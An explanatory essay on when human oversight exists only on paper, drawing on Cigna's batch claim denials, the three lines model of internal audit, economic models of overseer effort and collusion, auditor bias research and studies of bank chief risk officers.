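# Whether human oversight works when internal controls are weak and incentives are misaligned

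## What it means for oversight to exist only on paper

Human oversight means that someone checks work they did not do and has some power to have it changed. Banks use it for loans, companies for their accounts, public agencies for automated decisions, and AI companies for the release of new models. Laws and regulators often require it, but a required check can still leave every decision unchanged. Claims handling at Cigna, a large American health insurer, is a well-documented example.

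Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents and former employees, a Cigna program compared each diagnosis with a list of tests the company accepted for it and flagged the mismatches, which the doctors then refused. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor signed roughly 60,000 refusals in one month. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

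An *internal control* is a procedure inside an organisation that prevents or catches errors and misconduct, such as a second signature on a payment, a limit on who can open a database, or a monthly check of the books against the bank statement. *Oversight* means that someone other than the person doing the work checks whether the work and its controls are sound, and has some power to have them changed. A *decision right* is an assigned power to approve, refuse, stop or reverse something. Cigna's doctors had one, since a refusal on medical grounds needed their signature.

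Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide under rules, contracts and job descriptions, from *real authority*, which is effective influence over what happens. Real authority usually lies with whoever has the information. The doctors had formal authority over each claim, but the people who drew up the list had real authority. In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that the company would then reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save roughly $2.4 million. They added the test, and from then on the list largely determined the outcome of those claims before a doctor saw them.

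*Oversight on paper* has roles and procedures but could not, in practice, change a decision. An overseer has *independence* when their appointment, pay, career and access do not depend on the people under review. The doctors were Cigna employees, and every month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Writers on management and on AI often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed both literatures and proposed distinguishing the two by timing and level. Control is operational and takes place before or during the work to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterward or belongs to policy and governance, and it finds failures, gets them repaired, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. For example, a dose limit programmed into a hospital's infusion pump is a control,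 while a committee that reviews last month's dosing errors is doing oversight.

The boundary between oversight and control depends on how managers define the system. They can describe an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line as overseeing the line, or as a control within a larger system that includes her. Under either description, oversight can prevent harm only through some control. Testers who attack a system before its release may find a flaw, but the flaw remains until somebody has the means to fix it. Manheim and Homewood also criticize some uses of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, or can override, an automated system's output. They write that when the job is to approve what a computer has already determined, the person provides a "veneer of human oversight".

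### The three lines model

In a large organisation several people check the same work, and the three lines model is the usual way to describe their duties. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a blog post by Protecht, which sells risk software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, popularised the model in 2013, then revised it and dropped "defence" from the name (IIA, 2020). On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced that version with one of its *Statements of Position*, which is addressed primarily to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), written for an accounting firm's clients, explains that the core structure survived.

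The first line is the managers who deliver a product or service, own its risks and run the daily controls. The second line is the risk, compliance and security staff, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is the internal auditors, who check both and report to the board. In a bank, a lending manager decides on loans within limits. A credit-risk department under the chief risk officer monitors the limits and objects when lending gets too loose, and internal audit tests whether anyone acts on the objections.

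Some of these people are much more independent than others. The IIA's 2020 text described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their challenge is part of how management makes decisions. Internal auditors have more protection. They answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief, approves their plan and budget, and can meet the chief without management present. They should have unrestricted access to people and data. They make no management decisions and don't vouch for anything they have recently run.

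The board stands above all three lines. It sets how much risk the organisation may take, delegates the running of the business to management and is ultimately accountable. Most of what it knows comes from management's reports and from internal audit, so it may have full formal authority but very little real authority. The external auditor is outside the three lines. It is a separate firm that examines a company's statements or controls and gives an opinion on them. Some commentators have wanted to count external auditors and regulators as a fourth line. CAFRAL, a financial research centre set up by India's central bank, observes that this idea appears only at the side of the 2020 diagram.

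A company can fill every position on this map and still employ nobody who could stop a bad loan.

### Why organisations adopt checks and then work around them

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation that does not depend on dishonesty. Societies develop shared beliefs about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department, a safety committee or an audit function. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take the value of such structures for granted, whether or not they help a particular firm. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it resources, stability and better odds of survival, even if the structures do nothing for its work.

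General rules can be hard to apply to particular work, and sincere compliance takes time and money. An organisation that dropped its official structure would lose the legitimacy it brings, so it keeps the structure and lets daily work depart from it. This separation of an organisation's official structure from what its members do is called *decoupling*. *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that decoupling weakens internal coordination and control, since close inspection would expose the gap, and that people rely on good faith in each other instead.

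Cigna fits this description closely, if the former employees are right. The law required a doctor's review. Alan Muney, the physician and executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review of every refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. A former official recalled that the company's lawyers had reviewed and approved the idea for the system. Those lawyers read the law as satisfied by a doctor's signature, even though the list determined which claims were refused.

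Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that a gap between policy and practice is only one form of decoupling. Organisations now face so much pressure to show that they follow their policies that many do so conscientiously, even though the work has little connection to its purpose. A compliance officer may complete every item on a checklist that has no bearing on the firm's risks. Outsiders will find this harder to spot than a skipped review because all the records are in order.

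Organisations can also follow a practice without having a written policy on it. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) examined community policing across a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies. Agencies that practised it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing outside pressures. Desai argues that such agencies avoid written commitments so that they can change course. A missing document, like an existing one, is therefore weak evidence of whether a check operates in practice.

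### Four premises behind every human check

Whoever relies on a human check, whether a second signature or a board vote, is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. *Sight*: the overseer can see the problem, or some sign of it.
2. *Recognition*: the overseer can tell that it is a problem in the time allowed.
3. *Motive*: the overseer has reason to act.
4. *Force*: the overseer can make the refusal bind before the harm is done.

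The argument depends on all four premises. Suppose each premise holds in nine out of ten cases where the preceding ones hold. The check then stops about 66 per cent of harms (0.9 to the fourth power). If the premise about motive instead holds in only one case in ten, the figure drops to about 7 per cent, and perfecting the other three would raise it only to 10 per cent. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure with a similar structure, in which an organisation multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Their measure has no separate term for motive, although a reviewer who prefers not to notice problems will lower the detection rate.

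Weak internal controls undermine an overseer's ability to see a problem, recognise it and stop it, even when her motives are sound. In a company where one clerk can both register and pay suppliers, and nobody reconciles payments against deliveries, the clerk can invent a supplier without leaving any trace in the reports that reach the finance director. If the director asks for the raw ledger, she gets 40,000 lines with nothing to mark the odd ones and too little time to find them. Even if she finds the false supplier and forbids the payment, the clerk still has the access to send it.

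Misaligned incentives mainly weaken an overseer's motive to act. If the same finance director now has good reports and a lock on the payment system, she can see the problem, understand it and stop it. But if her bonus depends on a profit figure that an honest correction would reduce, she has a reason to leave the problem alone. Manheim and Homewood list organisational incentives against raising concerns among the ways oversight fails, and add that firms have reason to hide their failures or not to look very hard for them.

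Incentives also affect the other premises. A manager who wants approvals also decides how long an approval may take. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the physicians' campaign group PNHP, described Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do such cases well in that time. Knowing which premise failed first still helps in choosing a remedy. Better records do little if the reviewer's employer rewards approval, but even an independent reviewer needs records to check.

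Cigna's batch refusals fail most of the premises. The doctors did not see the file, could not have judged it in 1.2 seconds, and worked under a scorecard that counted speed. They may have met only the premise of force. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed against the refusal of a $350 blood test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld it. The other premises were met when he took the case to an outside reviewer, who did not work for Cigna, read the medical record and found the test justified. The reviewer's decision came seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so on its own figures outside review could reach at most one refusal in twenty.

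A seven-month delay is tolerable for a bill, because an insurer can pay late. When harm is quick or permanent, oversight has to take effect sooner, and sometimes no human can act in time. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise as it happens, so engineers have to build the limits in beforehand.

### Failures that are not oversight on paper

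A sound check will sometimes miss a problem. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 invoices are false, and an auditor draws 60 at random. She has the time and skill to spot any false invoice she draws, she wants to find it, and the company must act on what she reports. She will still draw none of the 50 about 4% of the time. Such a miss is bad luck and doesn't make the audit a sham, because a check should be judged by whether, as arranged beforehand, it could have changed the decision.

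Repeating a review helps to tell the two apart. A reviewer may miss a mistake through ordinary human error, or because she lacks the understanding to find that kind of mistake. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review reduces misses of the first kind but not the second. A second random sample would probably catch the false invoices, whereas a second doctor signing the same batch at the same speed would have caught nothing.

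Advice that was never meant to be binding is also different from oversight that exists only on paper. A security specialist whom a manager consults and then overrules has not failed as an overseer, because the decision was always the manager's. Internal auditors also have no decision-making authority by design, and their findings take effect only when the board or management acts on them. Oversight exists only on paper when an organisation presents an advisory role as one that can block decisions, for example by telling a regulator that its risk department "reviews" every product when the department can only comment. The same is true when a board files its auditors' reports and never acts on them, however good the auditors are.

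It is sometimes hard to tell whether oversight exists only on paper. Suppose a lender's software recommends an answer on each loan application, and a reviewer confirms or overturns it. She has the full file and twenty minutes, her pay does not depend on her answers, and her decision is final. In a year she overturns 2 recommendations out of 1,000. If the software made two errors, she may have caught both. If it made fifty, she let through at least 48 bad decisions, probably because months of agreeing with the software dulled her attention. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn against confusing a strong model with ceremonial review when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged. They call ceremonial review "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment, but they do not estimate how common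 it is.

The lender's reviewer may have prevented some errors before they reached her, if the software's builders took more care because they expected her to check its recommendations. Her job description satisfies all four premises, but her record is consistent with both effective oversight and oversight that exists only on paper. To find out which it is, the lender would have to see how she handles bad recommendations, for instance by adding a few to her queue without telling her.

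## Why an overseer may not use the right to say no

The lender's reviewer who overturned 2 recommendations in 1,000 had the file, enough time and the authority to make the final decision. Economists and psychologists have studied why someone in her position might still approve almost everything, and few of their explanations depend on her being lazy or dishonest. She may gain little from looking closely and lose more by refusing than by approving. She may also believe that nothing is wrong, partly because of who pays her.

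### How much effort to spend on checking

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and a company's management. The subordinate looks for a project to recommend, and the superior can overrule him. At the start neither knows what any project is worth, and each decides how much effort to spend finding out. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability E, which depends on her effort, and otherwise learns nothing.

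If the overseer learns the projects' values, she picks the one that is best for her. Otherwise, she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because it is worth something to her on average, while if she chose blindly she might pick a project that loses a lot of money. At E = 0.1, she therefore accepts nine recommendations in ten without knowing the values, which gives the subordinate real authority over those nine even though she has formal authority over all ten.

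Her choice of E depends on how good the recommendations are. Let B be the value to her of her best project, e the probability that the subordinate has found out what the projects are worth, and α the share of B she can expect when he gets his way. The closer their interests, the higher α is. Without looking she can expect αeB, and with full information she gets B, so the gain from looking is (1 − αe)B. She increases her effort until the cost of raising E a little further, written g′(E), equals that gain:

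(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Suppose B is 100 and g′(E) is 200E. If an unexamined recommendation is worth 40 to the overseer on average, looking gains her 60 and she chooses E = 0.3. If the recommendations improve until they are worth 80, looking gains her only 20 and she chooses E = 0.1. Her effort falls because there is less left to correct. Experimenters have looked for the same pattern in people who review automated recommendations. She is better off, because the expected loss from unexamined recommendations drops from 42 to 18, but she now prevents only a tenth of the loss that would occur without her, down from three tenths. Her lower effort is sensible if the remaining errors are small and she bears them herself, but her own stake B is a poor guide to how hard she should look if the errors are rare, very large and fall on the public.

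Overload makes a superior check less, too. If she checks one subordinate with probability 0.3, then with three subordinates and the same total capacity for work, she checks each with probability 0.1. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-run firm gives a superior more people than she can supervise well, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when she is too busy to interfere. Urgency also reduces checking, because each day spent investigating loses a day's profit. Company directors who start reading only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it.

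Adding a second overseer may not help. If two overseers split the stake equally, each gains less from checking and can hope that the other will do it. In the example with a gain of 60, each chooses E of about 0.13, which gives a 24% chance that at least one is informed, compared with 30% for a single overseer. This result depends on how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If one person can do only a limited amount of checking, extra overseers do add information.

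A right to overrule can reduce what the overseer learns. A subordinate who expects to dislike her choices has a reason to withhold information that would help her investigate, because it would make her more likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole find that when their interests are far apart, a subordinate shares more if nobody can overrule him.

The model's result depends on two assumptions. First, the uninformed superior is powerless because she would rather accept the subordinate's favourite project than do nothing. If some projects would lose her money and the subordinate can prove which, she keeps some power by refusing any project until he shows that it is not one of them. Second, the projects are unfamiliar, so nobody knows in advance which choice is wrong. Everybody knows that embezzlement and tax evasion are wrong, and in those cases more checking makes people behave better.

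### The price of a refusal

An overseer may also know the risk and approve anyway. Suppose a reviewer must approve or refuse a company's product, and that refusing would prevent any harm. Let q be the chance that the product is bad, d the chance that someone traces the harm to her, F the penalty she would then suffer, and c the personal cost of refusing, such as a smaller bonus or an angry manager. She gains from refusing only if

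q × d × F > c

Suppose an overseer is reviewing a product that has a 5% chance of being bad. If she approves it and it is bad, she has a 20% chance of facing a $100,000 penalty. Refusing would save her an expected penalty of $1,000 but cost her $3,000, so she approves the product. Suppose also that a bad product would do $10 million of harm to the public and that the delay from refusing would cost $100,000. The expected harm from approval is $500,000, five times the cost of the delay, so she should have refused.

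She will refuse this product only if d × F, now 20, exceeds c/q, which is 60. The company could make harm traceable to her in more than 60% of cases instead of 20%, or raise the penalty above 300. It could also bring her cost of refusing below 1, for example by no longer letting the product's managers decide her bonus.

With the same numbers, the public would want a refusal whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, because 1% of 10,000 equals the cost of delay. The reviewer refuses only above 15%, so products with a chance of harm between 1% and 15% pass when they should not. Perfect tracing would lower her threshold to 3%, but it would match the public's only if d × F were 300. Above 300, she would start refusing products that ought to go ahead, so harsher penalties are not always an improvement.

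Her incentives also determine whether she opens the file. If reading it would reveal for certain whether the product is bad, she would refuse the 5% of products that are bad and approve the rest. Her expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.15, so the file is worth 0.85 to her. It is worth 95 to the public, because the best policy without it is to refuse every product, at a loss of 100 each from delay, whereas with it only the bad products need to wait. If she would lose more than 0.85 by spending an hour reading the file, she won't read it, and her employer may then wrongly conclude that she lacks skill rather than motivation.

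Competition can discourage an overseer from refusing. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities. Careful checking takes time, so a firm that checks may lose the trade to one that doesn't. As more firms stop checking, the race speeds up, and the remaining firms stand to lose more by checking. Each firm can have good reason to abandon risk management even though they would all be better off if they all kept it, which Bouvard and Lee take as an argument for regulation.

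### Paying the supervisor to stay silent

The person under review also has a stake in the decision, and may share the gains from approval with the reviewer. Tirole (1985) built a theory of organisations around such coalitions in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal in 1986. He considered an owner, a supervisor and a worker, and argued that side deals between people in a hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information.

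Suppose an auditor finds evidence that would cost a manager 200. The manager will pay up to 200 to suppress it, so the owner must make an honest report worth more than that to the auditor. Doubling the manager's punishment to 400 also doubles the possible bribe and the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model this problem with audits that sometimes err. In their model, the owner should not threaten the heaviest possible punishment, even when auditing is free and the law sets no limit on penalties. But reports do little to deter a manager who can't lose much, and they find auditors useful only when the auditors have good information and the manager's liability is high.

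Rewarding honesty is expensive partly because the owner can't tell who needs the reward. A later paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), assumes that some auditors would never take a bribe and that the owner doesn't know which ones. The owner therefore has to pay every auditor for refusing bribes in order to deter the dishonest ones. If one auditor in ten is dishonest, the owner pays ten rewards to change one person's behaviour, and may prefer to tolerate some collusion, although this weakens the deterrent.

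A worker can also pay the supervisor to stop monitoring before she has found anything, a case that *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to Tirole's model. Because she has found nothing, she never has to write a false report, so the deal is likely to be harder to prove than one in which she does. The paper's analysis suggests that the owner can disregard such deals when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which is one more reason to fix weak records before blaming the people who read them.

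Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model has an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who costs money and is assumed never to collude. That assumption becomes doubtful when the manager has a say in who gets the audit contract.

### An independent risk manager on a trading floor

Banks try to restrain traders by giving the right to refuse a trade to someone whose pay does not depend on it. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) examines when this arrangement fails. In its model, a trader chooses between two assets with the same average return, one riskier than the other. A public signal indicates which is likely to pay off. The trader earns a reward if her asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she leans towards the riskier one. A risk manager then approves or refuses her choice. He gains a little if the asset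 succeeds, but approving it uses up capital that other trades need, and he learns how scarce capital is only after she has chosen.

When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader follows it only if

θ × p₂ × g₂ > (1 − θ) × p₁ × g₁

Here θ is the accuracy of the signal, g₂ and g₁ are the proposer's rewards if the safer or the riskier asset succeeds, and p₂ and p₁ are the chances that the risk manager approves each. He is less willing to approve a trade that goes against the signal. Knowing this, she may propose the safer asset from the start, so much of his influence may come from deterring proposals.

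The table applies the condition to a cost of capital that is equally likely to take any value in its range. Each figure shows how many times larger the trader's reward on the riskier asset can be before she ignores the signal.

| Arrangement | Signal right 70% of the time | Signal right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Risk manager with the same reward for either asset | 5.4 | 2.3 |
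| Risk manager with twice the reward for the riskier asset | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A risk manager with flat pay makes the trader much harder to tempt. One who gains twice as much from the riskier asset helps very little, and with the weaker signal he gives her worse incentives than automatic approval would, because he is more inclined to approve the wrong trade than the right one. Landier and colleagues also show that steeper bonuses for traders, or riskier assets, can make even a risk manager with flat pay ineffective, because they increase the trader's temptation while his independence stays the same.

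One remedy does not rely on the overseer's courage. A bank can charge a trader more for capital when a trade goes against the available information, and in one model a large enough surcharge always deters such trades. In practice, the surcharge works only if the information behind it is sound, and market prices can make risk look low just when it is building up. The Swiss bank UBS acknowledged in its 2008 report to shareholders on its mortgage-related losses that it had passed its low borrowing costs on to its business units without adjusting for how they used the money.

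Side payments make things worse, and they need not be cash. A trader can offer a risk manager a future career on the trading side. Landier and colleagues find that such deals are more likely to win over the risk manager the further the trader's possible gain exceeds his. Keeping his share of the profits small therefore makes him a better judge of a trade but also easier to win over. A bank that pays risk managers a flat salary thus has reason to restrict their moves to the trading desk as well. Landier and colleagues rely mostly on anecdotes from the financial crisis for evidence. One concerns Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €5 billion in January 2008 on a trader's unauthorised bets. The trader had once worked in its back office, and the bank's inquiry reported collusion by an employee who processed his trades.

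### Bias that the overseer does not notice

In all these models, people know what they are doing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors. Someone with a stake in a conclusion notices the evidence for it and examines contrary evidence more critically, without realizing it. Moore and colleagues called the gradual result "moral seduction".

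Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how cases like Enron develop. An auditor lets through an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful, so she lets that through too. In the third year she approves something that clearly breaks the rules and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they did. At each step honesty would bring a certain and immediate loss, while silence brings only a chance of disgrace later. Psychologists have found that people facing such a choice tend to gamble.

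An experiment with auditors supports part of the argument. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 employees of a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules left room for judgment. They told half that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

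The auditors had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron. The effect may therefore be larger among auditors who are less wary and have a real client. The experiment did not support a related idea, that people accept a slanted figure more readily than they would produce one. Requiring some auditors to work out their own valuation before seeing the company's made no significant difference to how often they approved.

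The 2010 article also tested whether biased people know that they are biased. In one experiment, 112 paid volunteers negotiated the sale of a company as buyers, sellers and agents for either side. Agents gave a public valuation and then a private one, with a $3 bonus if the private valuation was close to one made by a panel of professors. The private valuations still favoured the side each agent had represented, which suggests that the agents believed their own advocacy. However, $3 is a weak incentive, and a larger bonus might have made the agents try harder to be neutral.

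If this kind of bias is common, penalties have less effect than the veto calculation implies. A reviewer who sincerely reads a 5% risk as 1% will refuse only when d × F exceeds 300, five times the earlier figure. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), objected to defining the problem as intentional corruption for much the same reason. That definition suggests that exhortation or threatened sanctions will solve the problem, but neither works well on people who think they are already honest.

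### Reputation, professional norms and liability

Defenders of professional oversight reply that overseers have a lot to lose. An audit firm depends on its reputation, and investors can sue it if it approves false accounts. Some economists expected large firms to be especially hard to pressure, because no single client matters much to them. The ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, also requires members to be free of conflicts of interest and not to subordinate their judgment to others.

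These forces are real, and d and F already represent part of them. They are strong enough when harm appears soon, others can trace it to one person, and that person bears much of the penalty. An engineer who signs the calculations for a footbridge is in roughly this position. Her name is on the drawings, so her licence is at risk if the bridge sags in its first year, and a client who wants thinner beams can offer her little in comparison. Professional norms can help even when nobody would trace the harm, because they make approval itself uncomfortable, but only if the overseer recognises that the norm applies to the case.

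An audit firm may survive the loss of any one client, but a partner's career can depend on a single account. Moore and colleagues report that research on whether larger firms resist pressure better was inconclusive. The client's displeasure is immediate, while a lawsuit may come years after the audit or never. The law can also change the size of the penalty. Under joint and several liability, an investor who loses 500 can recover all of it from the auditor. In 1995 Congress moved securities fraud cases towards proportionate liability, under which the auditor pays only for its own share of the blame. If that share is a fifth and the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected penalty, d × F, falls from 100 to 20. That drop would lead the reviewer in the earlier example to approve the product instead of refusing it.

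Reputation also depends on whose opinion counts. Investors value an auditor who finds errors, but executives who choose the auditor may value one who is easy to work with. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior inside a firm may want a reputation for intervening only in important matters, since that encourages subordinates to take initiative. This can be good management, but it also makes her slower to refuse when she isn't sure whether a matter is important.

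The dispute over auditors was partly about how much proof reform requires. Nelson, a critic of the 2006 argument, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a point about the data, since Moore and colleagues conceded that there was only indirect evidence on whether letting clients hire and fire auditors lowered audit quality. A direct test came later, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

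Research on accountability suggests that people who must justify themselves to an audience whose views they know tend to find reasons for those views. They think more critically when they respect the audience's expertise, need its good opinion and can't easily guess what it wants to hear. Moore and colleagues therefore wanted legal protection for groups of experts inside audit firms who would promptly question their colleagues' work. Arthur Andersen already had such a group, but the firm's most senior leaders overruled its recommendations about the Enron account.

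## What chief risk officers changed in banks

Bank executives can overrule a risk manager, just as Arthur Andersen's leaders could overrule their own experts. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert his senior managers to the risks in subprime loans but could not restrain those managers. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) mention his case and ask whether banks take less risk when their risk managers have more power.

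A *chief risk officer* (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting the risks a firm takes. In a revised version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) report that 40% of the large American banks they studied had a CRO or an equivalent in 1994, and all did by 2008. Some of these banks came through the financial crisis of 2007–2008 much better than others, so having a CRO can't explain the difference. Researchers have therefore studied the CRO's rank and pay, who receives the CRO's reports, and what happened when a law forced banks to create the post.

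### Banks whose risk officers had more standing

In their 2010 paper, Ellul and Yerramilli scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) for each year from 1999 to 2007. The score had five parts, which they collected by hand from company filings. The table gives the average for each part across all banks and years.

| Part of the score | Average |
|---|---|
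| CRO is an executive officer | 52% of cases |
| CRO is among the five highest-paid executives | 20% of cases |
| CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 32% |
| An outside director on the board's risk committee has banking experience | 23% of cases |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 46% of cases |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the parts of their index using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves, but features that occur together are not necessarily the ones that restrain risk. Their ratio of the chief risk officer's pay to the chief executive's is also rough. Companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so in about four cases out of five Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the risk officer's pay from another executive's.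 In those cases the ratio partly reflects the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the rest of the top team.

They then compared each bank's score in 2006 with its condition in 2007 and 2008. They chose 2006 because a bank that saw the danger then could still sell mortgage securities easily and insure itself fairly cheaply. After allowing for size and other characteristics, high-scoring banks held fewer mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans. Judging by option prices, investors also expected smaller swings in these banks' shares. However, the 2010 paper found no significant difference in profitability, share returns or actual share volatility.

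The 2012 version covered 72 banks, added the presence of a CRO to the score and averaged the scores for 2005 and 2006. In this version, high-scoring banks also had better profits and share returns in the crisis. Strong risk management was linked to healthier loans in both versions, so that link is better supported than the one with profits.

The 2010 paper also followed banks from 2000 to 2008 and compared each bank with itself in other years. On the worst 5% of days for the stock market, the average bank's shares fell by 2.5%. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical bank's distance from the average, that fall was 1.5 percentage points smaller the next year. This is a very large effect for changes in pay rank and committee meetings, which suggests that other things were changing at the same time. When Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the chief executive's pay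 incentives, the result was no longer statistically significant, although it held up with a broader version of the score.

The study also examined the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. Banks with more experienced and active committees in 2006 held fewer risky securities during the crisis, while banks with higher relative CRO pay had lower overall risk. Over the longer period, higher CRO pay was linked to smaller losses on the market's worst days, and committee quality was linked to lower volatility. Since banks with powerful CROs often have active committees too, these results don't show which of the two a bank should strengthen first.

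### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious board may avoid risky loans and also hire a respected CRO. Its bank would do well in a crisis even if the CRO never changed a decision. If banks with strong CROs lose less than banks with weak CROs, the difference could therefore come entirely from their boards.

Causation could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to invest in managing them. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher risk-management scores at banks with larger derivatives trading operations and thinner capital. This pattern would hide some of a CRO's benefit, because the strongest risk departments would often be in the riskiest banks.

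Ellul and Yerramilli studied banks after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused unexpected losses at many of them. They tested whether the worst-hit banks then strengthened risk management most, as they would if banks adjusted their controls to their risks. These banks had lower risk-management scores than other banks from 1999 to 2009, and their scores rose no faster. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, who found that the institutions that did worst in 1998 were among the worst again in 2007–2008. Banks thus seem to have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, which shape both their lending and the standing of their risk officers.

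Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the influence of a fixed attitude to risk, but not of a change in attitude, such as when a bank has a scare, cuts its risks and promotes its CRO in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from its earlier history and from changes at similar banks, reasoning that a bank may copy its peers for reasons unrelated to its own appetite for risk. Those peers may have had the same scare, though. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole relationship, but they believe that both explanations matter in practice and are very difficult to tell apart.

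### Whether the risk officer reports to the board

A well-paid CRO may still have to go through the chief executive to get bad news to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010) examined this reporting line in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, a draft of an article published in 2012. They collected data on 372 American banks in 2006 but could determine whom the CRO reported to at only 85 of them. They measured the return from holding each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008, along with the bank's return on assets and equity.

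Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board did significantly better on all three measures, while those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than other banks. Most other risk management features that Aebi and colleagues tested made no significant difference. General measures of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

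Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive gains pay and prestige when the bank grows, and so judges risk differently from a CRO. A dominant chief executive may increase a bank's profits in good years and its losses in a crisis. Their result also fits a survey they cite, by Mongiardino and Plath, of 20 of the largest banks. It found that most had a CRO in 2007, but that the CRO's position and reporting line gave too little access to the chief executive and the board.

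This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study compares different banks in a single crisis, rather than the same banks before and after they changed their reporting lines. A board that insists on hearing from the CRO in person is probably attentive in other ways too. The result suggests that a direct line to the board is sensible, but it does not show how much a bank would gain by introducing one.

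### More derivatives after the appointment

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) tracked how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. Bank of America and Wells Fargo were among the banks whose derivatives holdings rose dramatically after they appointed CROs.

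Pernell and her colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that risk managers' goals had changed. They had gained influence by helping banks through the turbulent 1980s, then lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a disaster. To show their value, they began to promise higher profits relative to the risk taken, or *risk-adjusted returns*. A trade that earns 5 and could lose 10 returns 0.5 per unit of risk. One that earns 12 and could lose 20 returns 0.6, so a CRO with this aim prefers it even though the possible loss is twice as large.

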